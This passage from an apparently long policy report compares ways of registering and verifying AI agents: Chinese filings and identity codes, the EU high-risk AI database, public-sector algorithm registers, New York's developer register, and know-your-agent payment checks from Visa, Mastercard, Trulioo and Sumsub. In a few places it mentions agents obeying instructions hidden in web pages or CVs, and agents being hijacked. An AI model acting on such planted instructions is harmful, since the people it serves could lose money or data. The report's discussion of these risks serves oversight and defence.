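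- Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss them at all.

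A company that builds its app on a model someone else has filed doesn't have to repeat this process. It registers with the local office instead, and since April 2024 the CAC has told such companies to display the model's name and filing number in their apps. The public lists give the service, the company and the number, but not the test results or keyword lists, which stay private.

*China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the CAC's latest figures. In May and June 2026, 120 new services completed the national process, and local offices registered 68 apps and features that connect to models already on the list. The cumulative total reached 988.

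The Chinese term for the national process, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but "approves", the word in the English headline, describes the process better. The algorithm registry is an ordinary register, because companies launch first and the CAC checks their paperwork afterwards. The generative AI filing works as a licence, because a company must pass a test before it can open its service to the public.

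### What the filings have achieved

The CAC says it aims to protect users, national security and the public interest while letting the industry grow. The 2022 rules also let people switch off personalised recommendations and barred platforms from using algorithms to charge some customers unreasonably different prices. To enforce such rules, a regulator needs to know which companies run which algorithms and whom to contact, and the registry provides this information.

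The filings also seem to have built up regulators' expertise, as Sheehan argued in a 2023 paper. Sheehan also argued that they give regulators a tool they can reuse, and the CAC has done so, first for synthetic media and then for generative AI. There is much less evidence that filing made any algorithm fairer or safer. Companies write the assessments themselves, and the public entries are too general for outsiders to check.

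Content control is a large part of the generative AI filing. The 2023 rules require services to uphold "core socialist values", and the first group of risks in the technical standard includes content that incites subversion or harms national unity. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions, and that most Chinese chatbots refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Filing doesn't fully explain these refusals, since Chinese internet companies were already responsible for illegal content. But it moves the control to before launch, when companies that want to reach the market have a strong incentive to be too cautious.

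The evidence on how much the review burdens companies is mostly anecdotal. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked other companies what to change, and passed on its second attempt, in a process that took months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the government had cleared it. Still, the review is far from a block on new services, since 120 passed in two months. The CAC lists the services that pass but not those that fail or give up, so the total of 988 can't show how strict the review is.

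### The May 2026 opinions on agents

The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued their *Implementation Opinions* on agents on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* gives a full English translation.

In Chinese practice, "opinions" set a direction for officials and industry but create no offences or penalties of their own. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls these opinions "high-level". The lawyer Wang Xinrui describes them as a supporting document for the government's "AI+" policy of August 2025, which aims for more than 70% adoption of new-generation devices and agents by 2027. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, Wang thinks the opinions mainly address governments,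 public institutions, state-owned companies and the big platforms, which now have rules for running pilots and building infrastructure.

One sentence in item 4 covers the registration platform. It says officials should "explore the creation of agent registration platforms" that would manage agents' digital identities, help people and other agents find them, and hold declarations of what they can do. Users could look up who developed an agent, how the developer has deployed it, and its interface protocols and compliance certificates. The opinions don't set a deadline or specify who would run a platform, whether there would be one or several, who could search it, or whether any agents would have to register.

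Item 4 is in the chapter on foundations for development, alongside technical standards and a new internet architecture for agents, rather than in the chapter on security. This suggests that the platform is at least as much a directory as a safeguard. A logistics company's agent might search it for a customs agent that accepts the same protocol, and the planned fields suit that purpose. They would be less useful to a victim of fraud by an agent, because they include the agent's developer but not its operator or principal. Chinese police might not need the platform to fill that gap, since Chinese law has long required online services to verify their users' real identities. Police could use the platform to find a company, then use the company's records to find the account holder.

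Filing appears separately, in item 11, which sorts agents by where people use them. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant ministries would decide which uses to permit, and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the opinions rely on companies assessing themselves, reporting information and following platform and industry rules. A hospital's diagnostic agent would presumably fall into the first group and an agent that schedules meetings into the second. But the item refers to existing laws and standards for the details, so sector regulators would still have to specify what a hospital must file and by when.

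This approach requires filings where mistakes do the most harm, which is more sensible than requiring them for every agent. But a general-purpose agent can work across sectors, and the same assistant might schedule meetings and move the company's money. It would be better to base the filing duty on the actions an agent can take, so that an office agent would need a filing once it could make payments. Item 6 of the opinions already distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may make alone, but the opinions don't connect these categories to the filing duty.

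In a question-and-answer text issued with the opinions, a CAC official justifies the measures by saying that agents on phones and in the cloud are spreading quickly, and that their autonomy and broad permissions create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and loss of control. Geopolitechs describes the approach as deploying first and governing along the way. It reports that many Chinese experts consider American worries about runaway agents overstated, because people can still limit an agent's computing power, credit and access. That argument assumes someone sets those limits, which a registration platform does not do, although it could show which agents have them.

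### One code for each agent

The only part that exists so far is a set of technical standards, GB/Z 185-2026, which the standards authorities announced on 26 June 2026. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites a state television report that the standards provide a unified identity framework for all AI agents. They are legally only guidance, but *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a SESEC briefing for European standards bodies, reports that officials plan to make the identity code standards mandatory after testing them with pilot organisations. The officials gave no date. A mandatory code would presumably also bind foreign agents that operate in China.

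Two of the seven parts deal with identity. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes the process.

1. Someone applies to a registration service provider on behalf of an agent.
2. The provider verifies the agent, opens an account for it, assigns it an identity code and issues credentials.
3. Before two agents work together, each checks the other's identity. The credentials and the result of that check determine what each may access.
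4. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.

The credentials add the kind of authentication that Cybernetica wanted for Estonia's agent codes.

The ministry says each code belongs to a single agent, but its explanation doesn't define what counts as one. A company running 5,000 copies of a customer service agent might need one code or 5,000, and it might or might not need a new code if it replaces the underlying model. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can keep an instance unique without tying it to particular hardware, because anyone with the model's weights can run more copies. They add that a credential verifying an agent's identity can't guarantee its behavior, since the same model can respond differently to the same input.

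The codes are still at an early stage. In December 2025, 27 organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, became the first to pilot the underlying protocol, according to Ma, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that the organisers of a ceremony in Beijing had issued codes to more than 2,000 agents in key industries. TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) puts the number of active agents in China at 4.95 million that year. If the two counts use "agent" in the same sense, about one agent in 2,500 had a code.

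### From services to agents

The two-layer structure of the generative AI filings is their most useful feature to copy. A model's developer completes the full review once, and companies that build on the model register locally and cite its filing number. An agent register could work the same way, with a detailed entry for the product and a short one for each business that deploys it. If testers found that a model obeyed instructions hidden in web pages, the regulator could then look up every registered agent built on it.

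The review used for generative AI filings would be far too slow for individual agents, though nobody has proposed reviewing each agent this way. National and local offices together handled 188 services in two months. At that rate, 4.95 million agents would take them more than 4,000 years, and TechNode's source expects there could be 197 million agents by 2030. A register of that size would have to be automatic, so its entries would show only what the applicant had declared and what a computer could check.

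The tests don't fit agents well either. A thousand questions can show fairly well what a chatbot will write, because writing is all it does. What an agent does also depends on its tools, its permissions and the web pages it reads. A purchasing agent could answer every question acceptably and still pay a fake invoice. Its testers would have to put it in a simulated office with a simulated bank account, and repeat the test when its owner gave it new tools.

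The public-opinion test is also the wrong threshold for agents. An agent that reconciles a factory's accounts doesn't sway public opinion or mobilise people, and the generative AI rules exempt it if the factory uses it only internally, but it can still send the payroll to the wrong account. China would need a threshold based on what agents can do to money, data and equipment, which item 11 roughly attempts by listing sectors.

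Agents are also harder to keep track of than most things that governments register. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that more than 28,000 robots of 200 models have codes. The system follows each robot from production to recycling and records joint wear and battery condition. Unlike robots, software agents can copy themselves, and a company can shut down thousands at once. In July 2026 the operators of the chatbots Doubao and Qwen reportedly announced that they would close their personalised agents on the 15th, the day that separate rules on humanlike AI services took effect. A register that counted those agents would have been badly out of date the next day. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, quote an observer who thought that both compliance and poor commercial prospects might explain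 the closures. Some users were losing a long-term companion, so many of these "agents" were probably characters to talk to rather than software that files or buys things.

The existing filings work largely because a public chatbot needs a company behind it, which the CAC can pressure. Someone who downloads an open model and runs an agent at home has no such company, so the more promising place to check that agent is at the services it tries to use. On 4 November 2026, a research institute under the industry ministry and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, released a voluntary pact on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, the first of which is to build ways to verify agents. The article doesn't mention a duty to register agents or to turn away those without a code.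 But these companies make many of China's phones and run its largest shops and payment apps. If they began to require the code, a home user's agent could still draft emails but would have trouble making payments.

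## The EU database of high-risk AI systems and other AI registers as models

China's existing rules require companies to file services that can sway public opinion. Under the European Union's AI Act, registration depends on what an AI system is for. Providers must enter systems meant for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing, in a central database that is mostly open to the public. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, but the European Commission considers them covered by the Act's definition of an AI system, so an agent sold for one of these uses belongs in the database. The Commission is due to open the database in the second half of 2027.

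### Who has to register

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only specified uses within each area count as high-risk. Article 49 requires three kinds of entry.

- A provider registers itself and each high-risk system before putting the system on the market.
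- A provider may decide that its system falls in a listed area but poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must still register the system. A system that profiles people can't use this exemption.
- A public body registers its own use of a high-risk system. Private companies that use one don't have to, though they may volunteer.

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page for the database explains how to register a system. A company first proves its identity, with documents that vary between member states, and then fills in an online form for each system. It attaches the instructions for use and its own written declaration that the system conforms to the Act. Biometric systems also need a certificate from an outside body. Systems that control road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity go into national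 databases instead.

Listing a system in the EU database is registration rather than licensing, because no official has to approve an entry before the product goes on sale. A provider that fails to register a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower figure is the maximum.

### What an entry contains and who can read it

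According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, a high-risk system's entry in the EU database includes the provider's contact details, the system's trade name, a reference for tracing it, its intended purpose, and a concise description of the data it uses and how it works. The entry also lists the countries where the system is available and shows whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it. A public body's entry links to the provider's entry and summarizes an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and, where the law requires one, an assessment of the effects on data protection.

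The European Commission's *Article 71* requires most of the information in the EU database to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable, so other software could look up an entry automatically. Only the authorities can see entries for tests in real-world conditions, unless the provider agrees to publish them.

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. *Annex II*, by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, marks the fields that don't apply to these systems, including the description of how the system works, the instructions for use and the summaries of both assessments.

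Police forces have an understandable reason to keep some of this information from the public, but that doesn't explain why the supervisors' copy should omit it. Supervisors can demand the documents from a provider or police force, but the register does little to help them decide which systems to ask about.

### Later dates and fewer fields

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed the main rules for systems in the Annex III areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk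 systems by October 2026.

The Omnibus didn't postpone the duty to register in Article 49. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, points out that companies might therefore still have had to register by 2 August 2026, in a database that did not yet exist. The more sensible reading is that they have nothing to register until December 2027, because the article that defines high-risk systems doesn't apply until then. The legislators could have settled this in one sentence, but companies have to work it out from two separate parts of the Act.

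In late August 2026 the European Commission already had a website for the database. Its page *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* described it as the official database but was labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept".

The Commission had also wanted to drop the registration duty for systems whose providers consider them exempt. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole in enforcement. The final text kept the duty, as Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* also notes, but requires less information.

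The Omnibus deleted two fields from these entries: the countries where the system is available, and a short summary of why the provider considers it not to be high-risk. The provider must still name the legal condition it relies on, so a reader might learn that a hiring tool performs "a narrow procedural task", but not what the task is or why the provider thinks it is narrow. National authorities can request the full assessment, but journalists and rejected applicants can't, even though they are the people most likely to notice that a supposedly minor tool is deciding who gets an interview.

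Many existing products will stay out of the database for longer, because the Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If one unit was sold before the 2027 deadline, the exemption also covers later units of the same product. This rule suits a machine that stays the same for ten years better than an agent whose provider replaces the underlying AI model every few months. An agent already on the market might never appear in the database if replacing its AI model doesn't count as a significant design change.

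### A shopping agent and a recruitment agent

An agent that compares prices and buys groceries does not have to be in the database. Annex III doesn't list shopping, so the agent's provider doesn't have to file even the shorter entry for exempt systems. The agent may have to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but that is a separate duty. It might have to be registered if it also assessed whether a shopper could afford to pay in instalments, because Annex III lists evaluating people's creditworthiness. If it only forwarded the shopper's credit application to a lender, the lender's scoring system would be the one to register.

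A recruitment agent that reads CVs, ranks the applicants and invites the best five to interview would clearly have to be registered. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Ranking applicants by their personal qualities also involves profiling them, so the provider can't claim the exemption from high-risk status. The provider of an agent that only converted CVs to a common format probably could claim it, and would then file a shorter entry.

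The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An American company whose agent ranks applicants for a job in Lyon would have to register the agent.

The product would have one entry, however many employers used it. A private bank in Lyon that used the agent would not have to appear in the database, but the city council would have to register its use. An applicant rejected by the bank couldn't rely on the database to learn that the bank used the agent, but the Act requires employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps decide about them. She could then look up the product and read its intended purpose, though not how the bank had configured it.

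A general-purpose agent could become a high-risk system without any change to its software. An employer might ask an agent sold for scheduling and email to rank 300 job applicants. Under the Act, a company that gives a system a new high-risk purpose counts as its provider, so the employer would take on all of a provider's duties, including registration. Few employers are likely to know this. The original provider would not have to help with compliance if it had clearly specified that its product was not to be changed into a high-risk system. Providers of general-purpose agents will probably all put that in their terms.

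### A record of purpose, not of conduct

The recruitment agent's entry describes what its provider intended it to do. It doesn't stop the agent from ranking applicants by age, emailing their medical details to the wrong person or following an instruction hidden in a CV. The entry would not change after any of these mistakes unless the provider withdrew or recalled the product.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes to check each action against an agent's recorded authority while the agent is running. The EU database has no comparable function. It also gives recipients no way to confirm that a message came from a registered agent. An impostor could quote the traceable reference from the agent's entry, and the database holds no key for checking the sender's signature.

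This criticism applies more to the database than to the Act as a whole, which also requires providers of high-risk systems to design them to keep logs and allow human oversight, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. But the incident reports go to the authorities and are not included in the public entry, where an employer choosing between two recruitment agents would find them most useful.

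Otsuka and colleagues observe that the Act classifies risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. Someone harmed by a recruitment agent could use the database to find its provider, but other law would determine whether the provider or the employer owed compensation.

Most agents probably fall outside the database. An estimate from when the Commission was preparing the Act was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. That figure predates today's agents, but writing code, searching the web, answering customers and buying goods aren't among the uses the Act lists as high-risk. An agent that empties a company's bank account by mistake could be lawfully unregistered. The Omnibus did little to change this. It mentions agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, not in the registration rules.

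### The case for a short list

Adding every shopping assistant to the database would also make the systems that affect people's rights harder to find, and supervisors would have less time for each of them. The database exists mainly to protect people from decisions about their jobs, schooling, benefits and liberty. Someone refused asylum or a job has a strong interest in knowing that software was involved, and had no say in choosing it. A shopper has less need of the database, because she chose her agent and can usually return what it buys.

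Besides registration, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their risks, control the quality of their training data, prepare technical documentation and assess their conformity. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already overregulates and requires too much of these systems, and that the Omnibus mostly provided extra time. Adding shopping agents to Annex III just to get them into the database would impose all of these requirements on them.

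That is a good argument against extending Annex III, but a weaker one against registering more agents. The entries for exempt systems show that the EU can require a few facts from a provider without imposing the rest of the regime. A similar short entry for agents that can spend money or enter contracts would be a small burden and would help trace the company behind an agent, which was never the main purpose of the high-risk list.

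### What happened to registers of public-sector algorithms

The EU database has no compliance record yet, but governments have already tried to register the algorithms they use themselves. This should be easier than registering private agents, since a government can give orders to its own departments.

The United Kingdom published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021. Departments use it to describe tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. In November that year, The Guardian reported that no department had registered a tool since. Publication then sped up, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. The National Audit Office's survey of government bodies in autumn 2023 had found 74 uses of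 AI in operation. Not all of these would have needed a record, but the gap suggests that many tools were missing from the register.

The Netherlands opened its algorithm register in December 2022, and it passed 1,000 entries in 2025. But when the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations in 2024 which AI systems they were using or testing, they reported 433, of which only 5% (about 22) were in the register. Registration was still voluntary for most of these organisations, and the register also includes simpler algorithms and entries from municipalities, so it could grow quickly and still miss most of central government's AI.

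The auditors also found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of their systems. This may partly explain the missing entries. An official can't describe a system's risks in a public register if nobody has assessed them, and would be reluctant to admit publicly that nobody has.

Inventories can also be wrong about the systems they include. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15 of the 20 federal agency AI inventories it examined, even though the agencies were describing their own software and had no commercial secrets to protect from competitors.

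### New York's register of developers

New York will register the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026. From 1 January 2027, a "large frontier developer" must file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and the people the state can contact. The company must renew it periodically and after significant changes.

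The threshold covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must also publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. According to the governor's office, the maximum penalty for failing to file required reports or making false statements is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

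New York's register should be much easier to keep complete than the EU database, because only a few companies meet the threshold and they are well known in the industry. But it won't reveal much about any particular agent. OpenAI would file once for the company, but a start-up that built a recruitment agent on OpenAI's model wouldn't file, and neither would the employer using the agent. New York's register would help a regulator who needs to reach a model's developer during an incident, while the EU database would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what a hiring tool is for.

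### Keeping a register complete and current

The British and Dutch experience suggests that a duty to register achieves little if ignoring it has no consequences. The AI Act has a better mechanism for public bodies, which must check that a high-risk system is in the database before using it and may not use it if it isn't. A provider that wants to sell to a city council therefore has a commercial reason to register, even without inspections. Private employers have no equivalent duty, and extending it to them would probably add more entries than raising the fines would.

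A register also needs an independent estimate of what it is missing. Auditors found the Dutch gap by asking organisations which systems they used and comparing the answers with the public list. Procurement records could serve the same purpose for government software. For private agents, a regulator could compare the register with the operators whose signed requests web-security companies see. This would miss agents that don't identify themselves, but would show whether even the cooperative operators had registered.

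Keeping entries current is harder for agents than for most products. The AI Act requires providers to keep their entries up to date but doesn't set an interval for confirming them, so an abandoned entry can look the same as an accurate one. An agent registry could make each entry lapse after six months unless the provider confirmed it, and require an update whenever the agent gained the power to make payments or delete data. Expiry would also remove entries for agents whose providers had gone out of business without telling the registry.

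Finally, a public list makes enforcement easier only if its entries give supervisors something to check. The AI Act expects authorities to use the database to look for providers that have wrongly exempted themselves. They could, for example, pick a hundred exempt hiring tools at random and request the assessments. But with the summaries of providers' reasons removed, authorities will have little basis for choosing whom to investigate, and they won't be able to tell weak reasons from good ones until they request the assessments.

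## Know-your-agent services sold to merchants, banks and card networks

Several companies now sell checks meant to help a shop tell whether the agent on its website really is the product in a given EU database entry. The database itself will not help with this. Visa and Mastercard keep lists of shopping agents they have approved. Identity companies such as Trulioo and Sumsub, which already run know-your-customer checks for other firms, offer to verify the business or person behind an agent.

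Merchants have a practical reason to want these services. Forestell (2025), in *From bot to buyer*, points out that merchants spent decades tuning their fraud systems to catch behaviour that doesn't look human, so those systems can flag a customer's own agent as well as a card thief's bot. Forestell is Visa's product chief and has a product to sell, but merchants do seem to have trouble telling AI agents from other visitors. Only 23% of 1,185 merchants in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates could clearly identify AI-driven traffic, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which a Visa subsidiary commissioned.

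### Trulioo's agent passport

Trulioo and the payments company PayOS proposed their framework in a 2025 white paper, Trulioo and PayOS's *Know Your Agent (KYA)*. Trulioo describes five steps:

1. Verify that the agent's developer is a legitimate business.
2. Lock the agent's code, so that only the approved version can run.
3. Capture the user's permission.
4. Issue a "Digital Agent Passport", a signed credential that a shop can check.
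5. Keep looking up the agent's status while it is in use, and react at once if its code changes or the user withdraws consent.

The second step is the hardest to deliver. A developer can compute a hash, a short string, from its software and recompute it later to detect any change. But a shop receives only messages over the internet and can't see which software produced them, so it would have to trust a report from the developer or from tamper-resistant hardware. Locking the code also wouldn't stop a prompt injection.

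Trulioo's current service is narrower than the framework. On 1 December 2026, Trulioo's *Know Your Agent (KYA)* still listed it as in alpha, an early test stage. Trulioo runs business and anti-money-laundering checks on the developer and confirms that the developer controls its web domain. It then records an "agent fingerprint", which it describes as signals about the agent's declared purpose, scope, authorisation and permissions, not as a measurement of the software. The product page does not mention a code lock or a step in which the shopper consents.

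The passport expires after a set time, lists what the agent may do, and can be revoked. A shop looks it up through Trulioo's interface and then applies its own policy. Trulioo warns that verification doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave. Trulioo had earlier promised that every action would be traceable to a verified human, but the alpha version ties an agent to a verified organisation.

Trulioo also keeps a log where others can confirm that it recorded a credential's issuance. Such a log is meant to stop an issuer from quietly rewriting its records. Trulioo discloses that it countersigns this log itself, with no independent witnesses and no way to detect a "split view", in which an issuer shows different versions to different people. A shop that uses the log therefore still has to trust Trulioo. The company also hosts a directory of customers' agents, but cautions that a listing doesn't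 prove that the customer controls the agent's domain or holds its private key.

### Sumsub's check on the person

Sumsub's AI Agent Verification, launched in January 2026, links AI agents to verified people. Help Net Security's *Sumsub’s AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity* says the product aims to let businesses accept automation when a verified person is behind it, whereas most platforms block automation by default. According to Biometric Update's *Sumsub, Teleport each release tools for managing AI agents at scale*, the product combines signals from the user's device, a risk score, a search for networks of "mules" (people who let criminals use their accounts) and liveness detection, which tests whether a camera is pointed at a live person.

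If an AI agent logged in to a customer's account at a currency exchange and started a transfer, the exchange would presumably notice signs of automation, score the risk and, if the score was high, ask the customer to show her face. Because the agent needs no key or register entry, this approach could reach agents that run in the customer's own browser, which signature checks miss, if the exchange notices them.

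A face check shows only that the customer is present, not that she approved a particular transfer or amount, unless the screen asks her to confirm them. It also prevents an agent from working overnight unless the customer wakes up to take a selfie. One alternative is to check the customer once and put the result in a credential that the agent carries. Sumsub does this with a company called Sumvin, whose agent credential contains Sumsub's verification. This spares the customer repeated checks, but the shop learns less about whether she is present at the time of the purchase.

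### How a shop checks an agent against a card network's list

Mastercard (2025) announced Agent Pay on 29 April 2025, and Visa released its Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October that year. Cloudflare worked with both companies. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that both schemes authenticate agents with Web Bot Auth, the convention that ChatGPT's agent uses to sign its requests. The main difference is that OpenAI publishes its public key on its own domain, while Visa and Mastercard each host a directory of keys for the agents they have registered. With either scheme, a valid signature therefore shows both that the message came from someone holding the agent's key and that the network has accepted the agent.

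When a signed request reaches a shop that uses Cloudflare, Cloudflare runs these checks:

1. It confirms that the request contains a signature and the details needed to verify it.
2. It reads the key's identifier and, if it doesn't already have the key, fetches it from the directory.
3. It confirms that the signature is still within its period of validity.
4. It checks that nobody has recently used the same "nonce", a sequence that should appear only once.
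5. It reads a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.
6. It reconstructs the text that the agent should have signed.
7. It verifies the signature against that text with the public key.

In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature lasts an hour and covers the shop's domain and the page's address. A thief who copied the request couldn't send it again, because the nonce would already have been used, or send it to another shop, because the domain would be wrong. The signature doesn't cover the contents of the basket or the price. Visa's protocol has further signatures for recognising the customer and for payment.

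The shop can leave these checks to Cloudflare. Lohe and Allen describe a planned setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past the shop's other bot filters. That is convenient for small shops, but it would also admit an approved agent that an attacker had hijacked. It would be safer to let approved agents skip the test for being human while keeping the limits on how fast they can send requests or how much they can order.

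### One purchase from enrolment to settlement

Suppose a shopper wants running shoes for no more than $150 and uses a start-up's agent with her Visa card.

1. The start-up applies to Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme. VentureBeat reports that Visa vets each agent and gives it a signing key. Visa now vouches that the agent met its standards.
2. The shopper adds her card. A substitute number, called a token, replaces the card number, so the agent can pay without seeing the real one. Her bank normally vouches at this point that the card is hers.
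3. She tells the agent what she wants. Only the start-up has a record of her words.
4. The agent visits a shoe shop and sends a request with the browsing tag. Cloudflare vouches to the shop that the signature is valid and that the key is in Visa's directory.
5. If she has agreed to it, the agent passes on her email address, loyalty number or a reference to a card the shop already has on file. The agent vouches that it is working for this customer.
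6. The agent sends a request with the paying tag, along with the token.
7. The shop's payment company sends the charge through Visa to her bank. By approving it, the bank vouches that the account can cover the amount and that it sees no reason to suspect fraud.
8. A day or two later, the bank pays the shop's payment company through Visa, and the shop receives the price less fees.

If the agent had bought hiking boots for $140, all these checks would have succeeded. The shop knew that the agent was approved and the card was good, but it had only the agent's word that the shopper wanted what was in the basket.

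Mastercard has a partial remedy called Verifiable Intent, announced on 5 March 2026. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* says it links the customer's identity, her instructions and the outcome in one tamper-resistant record. The third step would then produce evidence that the shop and the bank could use, and anyone could compare the request for "running shoes" with the purchase of boots. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power Agentic Commerce* quotes chief executive Michael Miebach as saying that a customer could use Verifiable Intent to show that she never wanted a purchase, and then dispute the charge in the usual way.

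A record like this works best for instructions that software can compare, such as a price or a flight number, and helps less when the customer delegates a choice. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard video in which a granola bar maker gives her agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign. The agent buys images, music and a script as well as the advertising. She has approved a total and a purpose, so if she later objects to a $60 music licence, the record will show only that the agent stayed within the budget.

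### What each service has evidence of

A check on an agent can provide evidence about its operator, its software or its customer's consent, and services differ in which of these they cover.

| Service | Operator | Software | Customer's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trulioo passport, December 2026 | Business and money-laundering checks, control of a web domain | Declared purpose, permissions and scope | No separate step on the product page |
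| Biometric Update on Sumsub, January 2026 | Identity check on a person | Device signals and a risk score | Liveness check, which shows presence |
| VentureBeat on Visa, October 2025 | Visa's vetting | A registered signing key | The agent's signed statement that it is browsing or paying |
| PYMNTS on Mastercard, March 2026 | Mastercard's registration | A registered agent identity | Verifiable Intent record of her instructions |

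The evidence about operators is the strongest, because checking businesses and people is an established trade that uses official records. The evidence about software is limited, and none of these descriptions includes a test of whether the agent resists hidden instructions or stays within a budget. Visa's vetting may cover this, but Visa has not published what it tests.

In *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the description that accompanies its sample code, Visa promises merchants that they can verify that an agent "has the user's permission to act". But the agent signs with its own key, so a shop that checks only this signature is relying on the agent's claim about the customer and Visa's judgement that the agent is honest. The payment token is better evidence because somebody had to enrol the card, but it shows permission to pay in general, not permission to buy a particular item.

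### Adoption by late 2026

Few purchases go through these systems so far. On 27 October 2026 Visa reported nearly 50 AI partners in production and said it expected to double that number in the coming months. Chief executive Ryan McInerney told investors that "it all remains very small" beside the rest of Visa's business (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents.

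Hobart-Williams also reports that in July Mastercard cited research estimating that agents account for 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. If both figures are right, the average agent purchase is about half the value of the average online purchase. The figures don't show how many of these agents passed a know-your-agent check, and some may have just typed in a card number.

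In September 2025 Mastercard planned to enable all its US cardholders for Agent Pay by that year's holiday season. In 2026 it reported launches in the United States, pilots in Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Latin America, and the first transactions in New Zealand, with the bank Westpac. Cardholders don't have to do anything for their cards to be enabled, so these announcements show where people could use Agent Pay but not how many do. Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, told Roberts in October 2026 that mass-market agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots had brought "a bit of a turning point", but Roberts gives no transaction figures from Mastercard.

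Most shops will probably get know-your-agent checks from the companies that already process their payments. Worldpay agreed in August 2025 to offer Trulioo's framework to its merchants, according to PYMNTS's *Worldpay and Trulioo Partner on Know Your Agent for Merchants*. PYMNTS's *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform* reports that Fiserv, another large processor, is building Mastercard's Agent Pay into its platform. Visa also plans to open its Agentic Ready programme to merchants and payment providers in Europe, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (19 November 2026).

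Vendors' forecasts have been unreliable. In PYMNTS's July 2025 article *Trulioo Bets on a Digital Agent Passport to Keep Bots Honest*, Trulioo's chief executive, Vicky Bindra, expected a tipping point "in three or four months". Seventeen months later, Trulioo's product was still in alpha.

Customers may care more about human support and control over purchases than about whether an agent is certified. In a PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 35% of 5,241 consumers said they would give an agent access to their saved payment details. Asked what would make them comfortable with agents that act alone, 40% chose human support when something goes wrong, 37% chose approving each purchase, and only 22% chose an agent certified by a trusted network or brand.

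### Whether the checks reduce fraud

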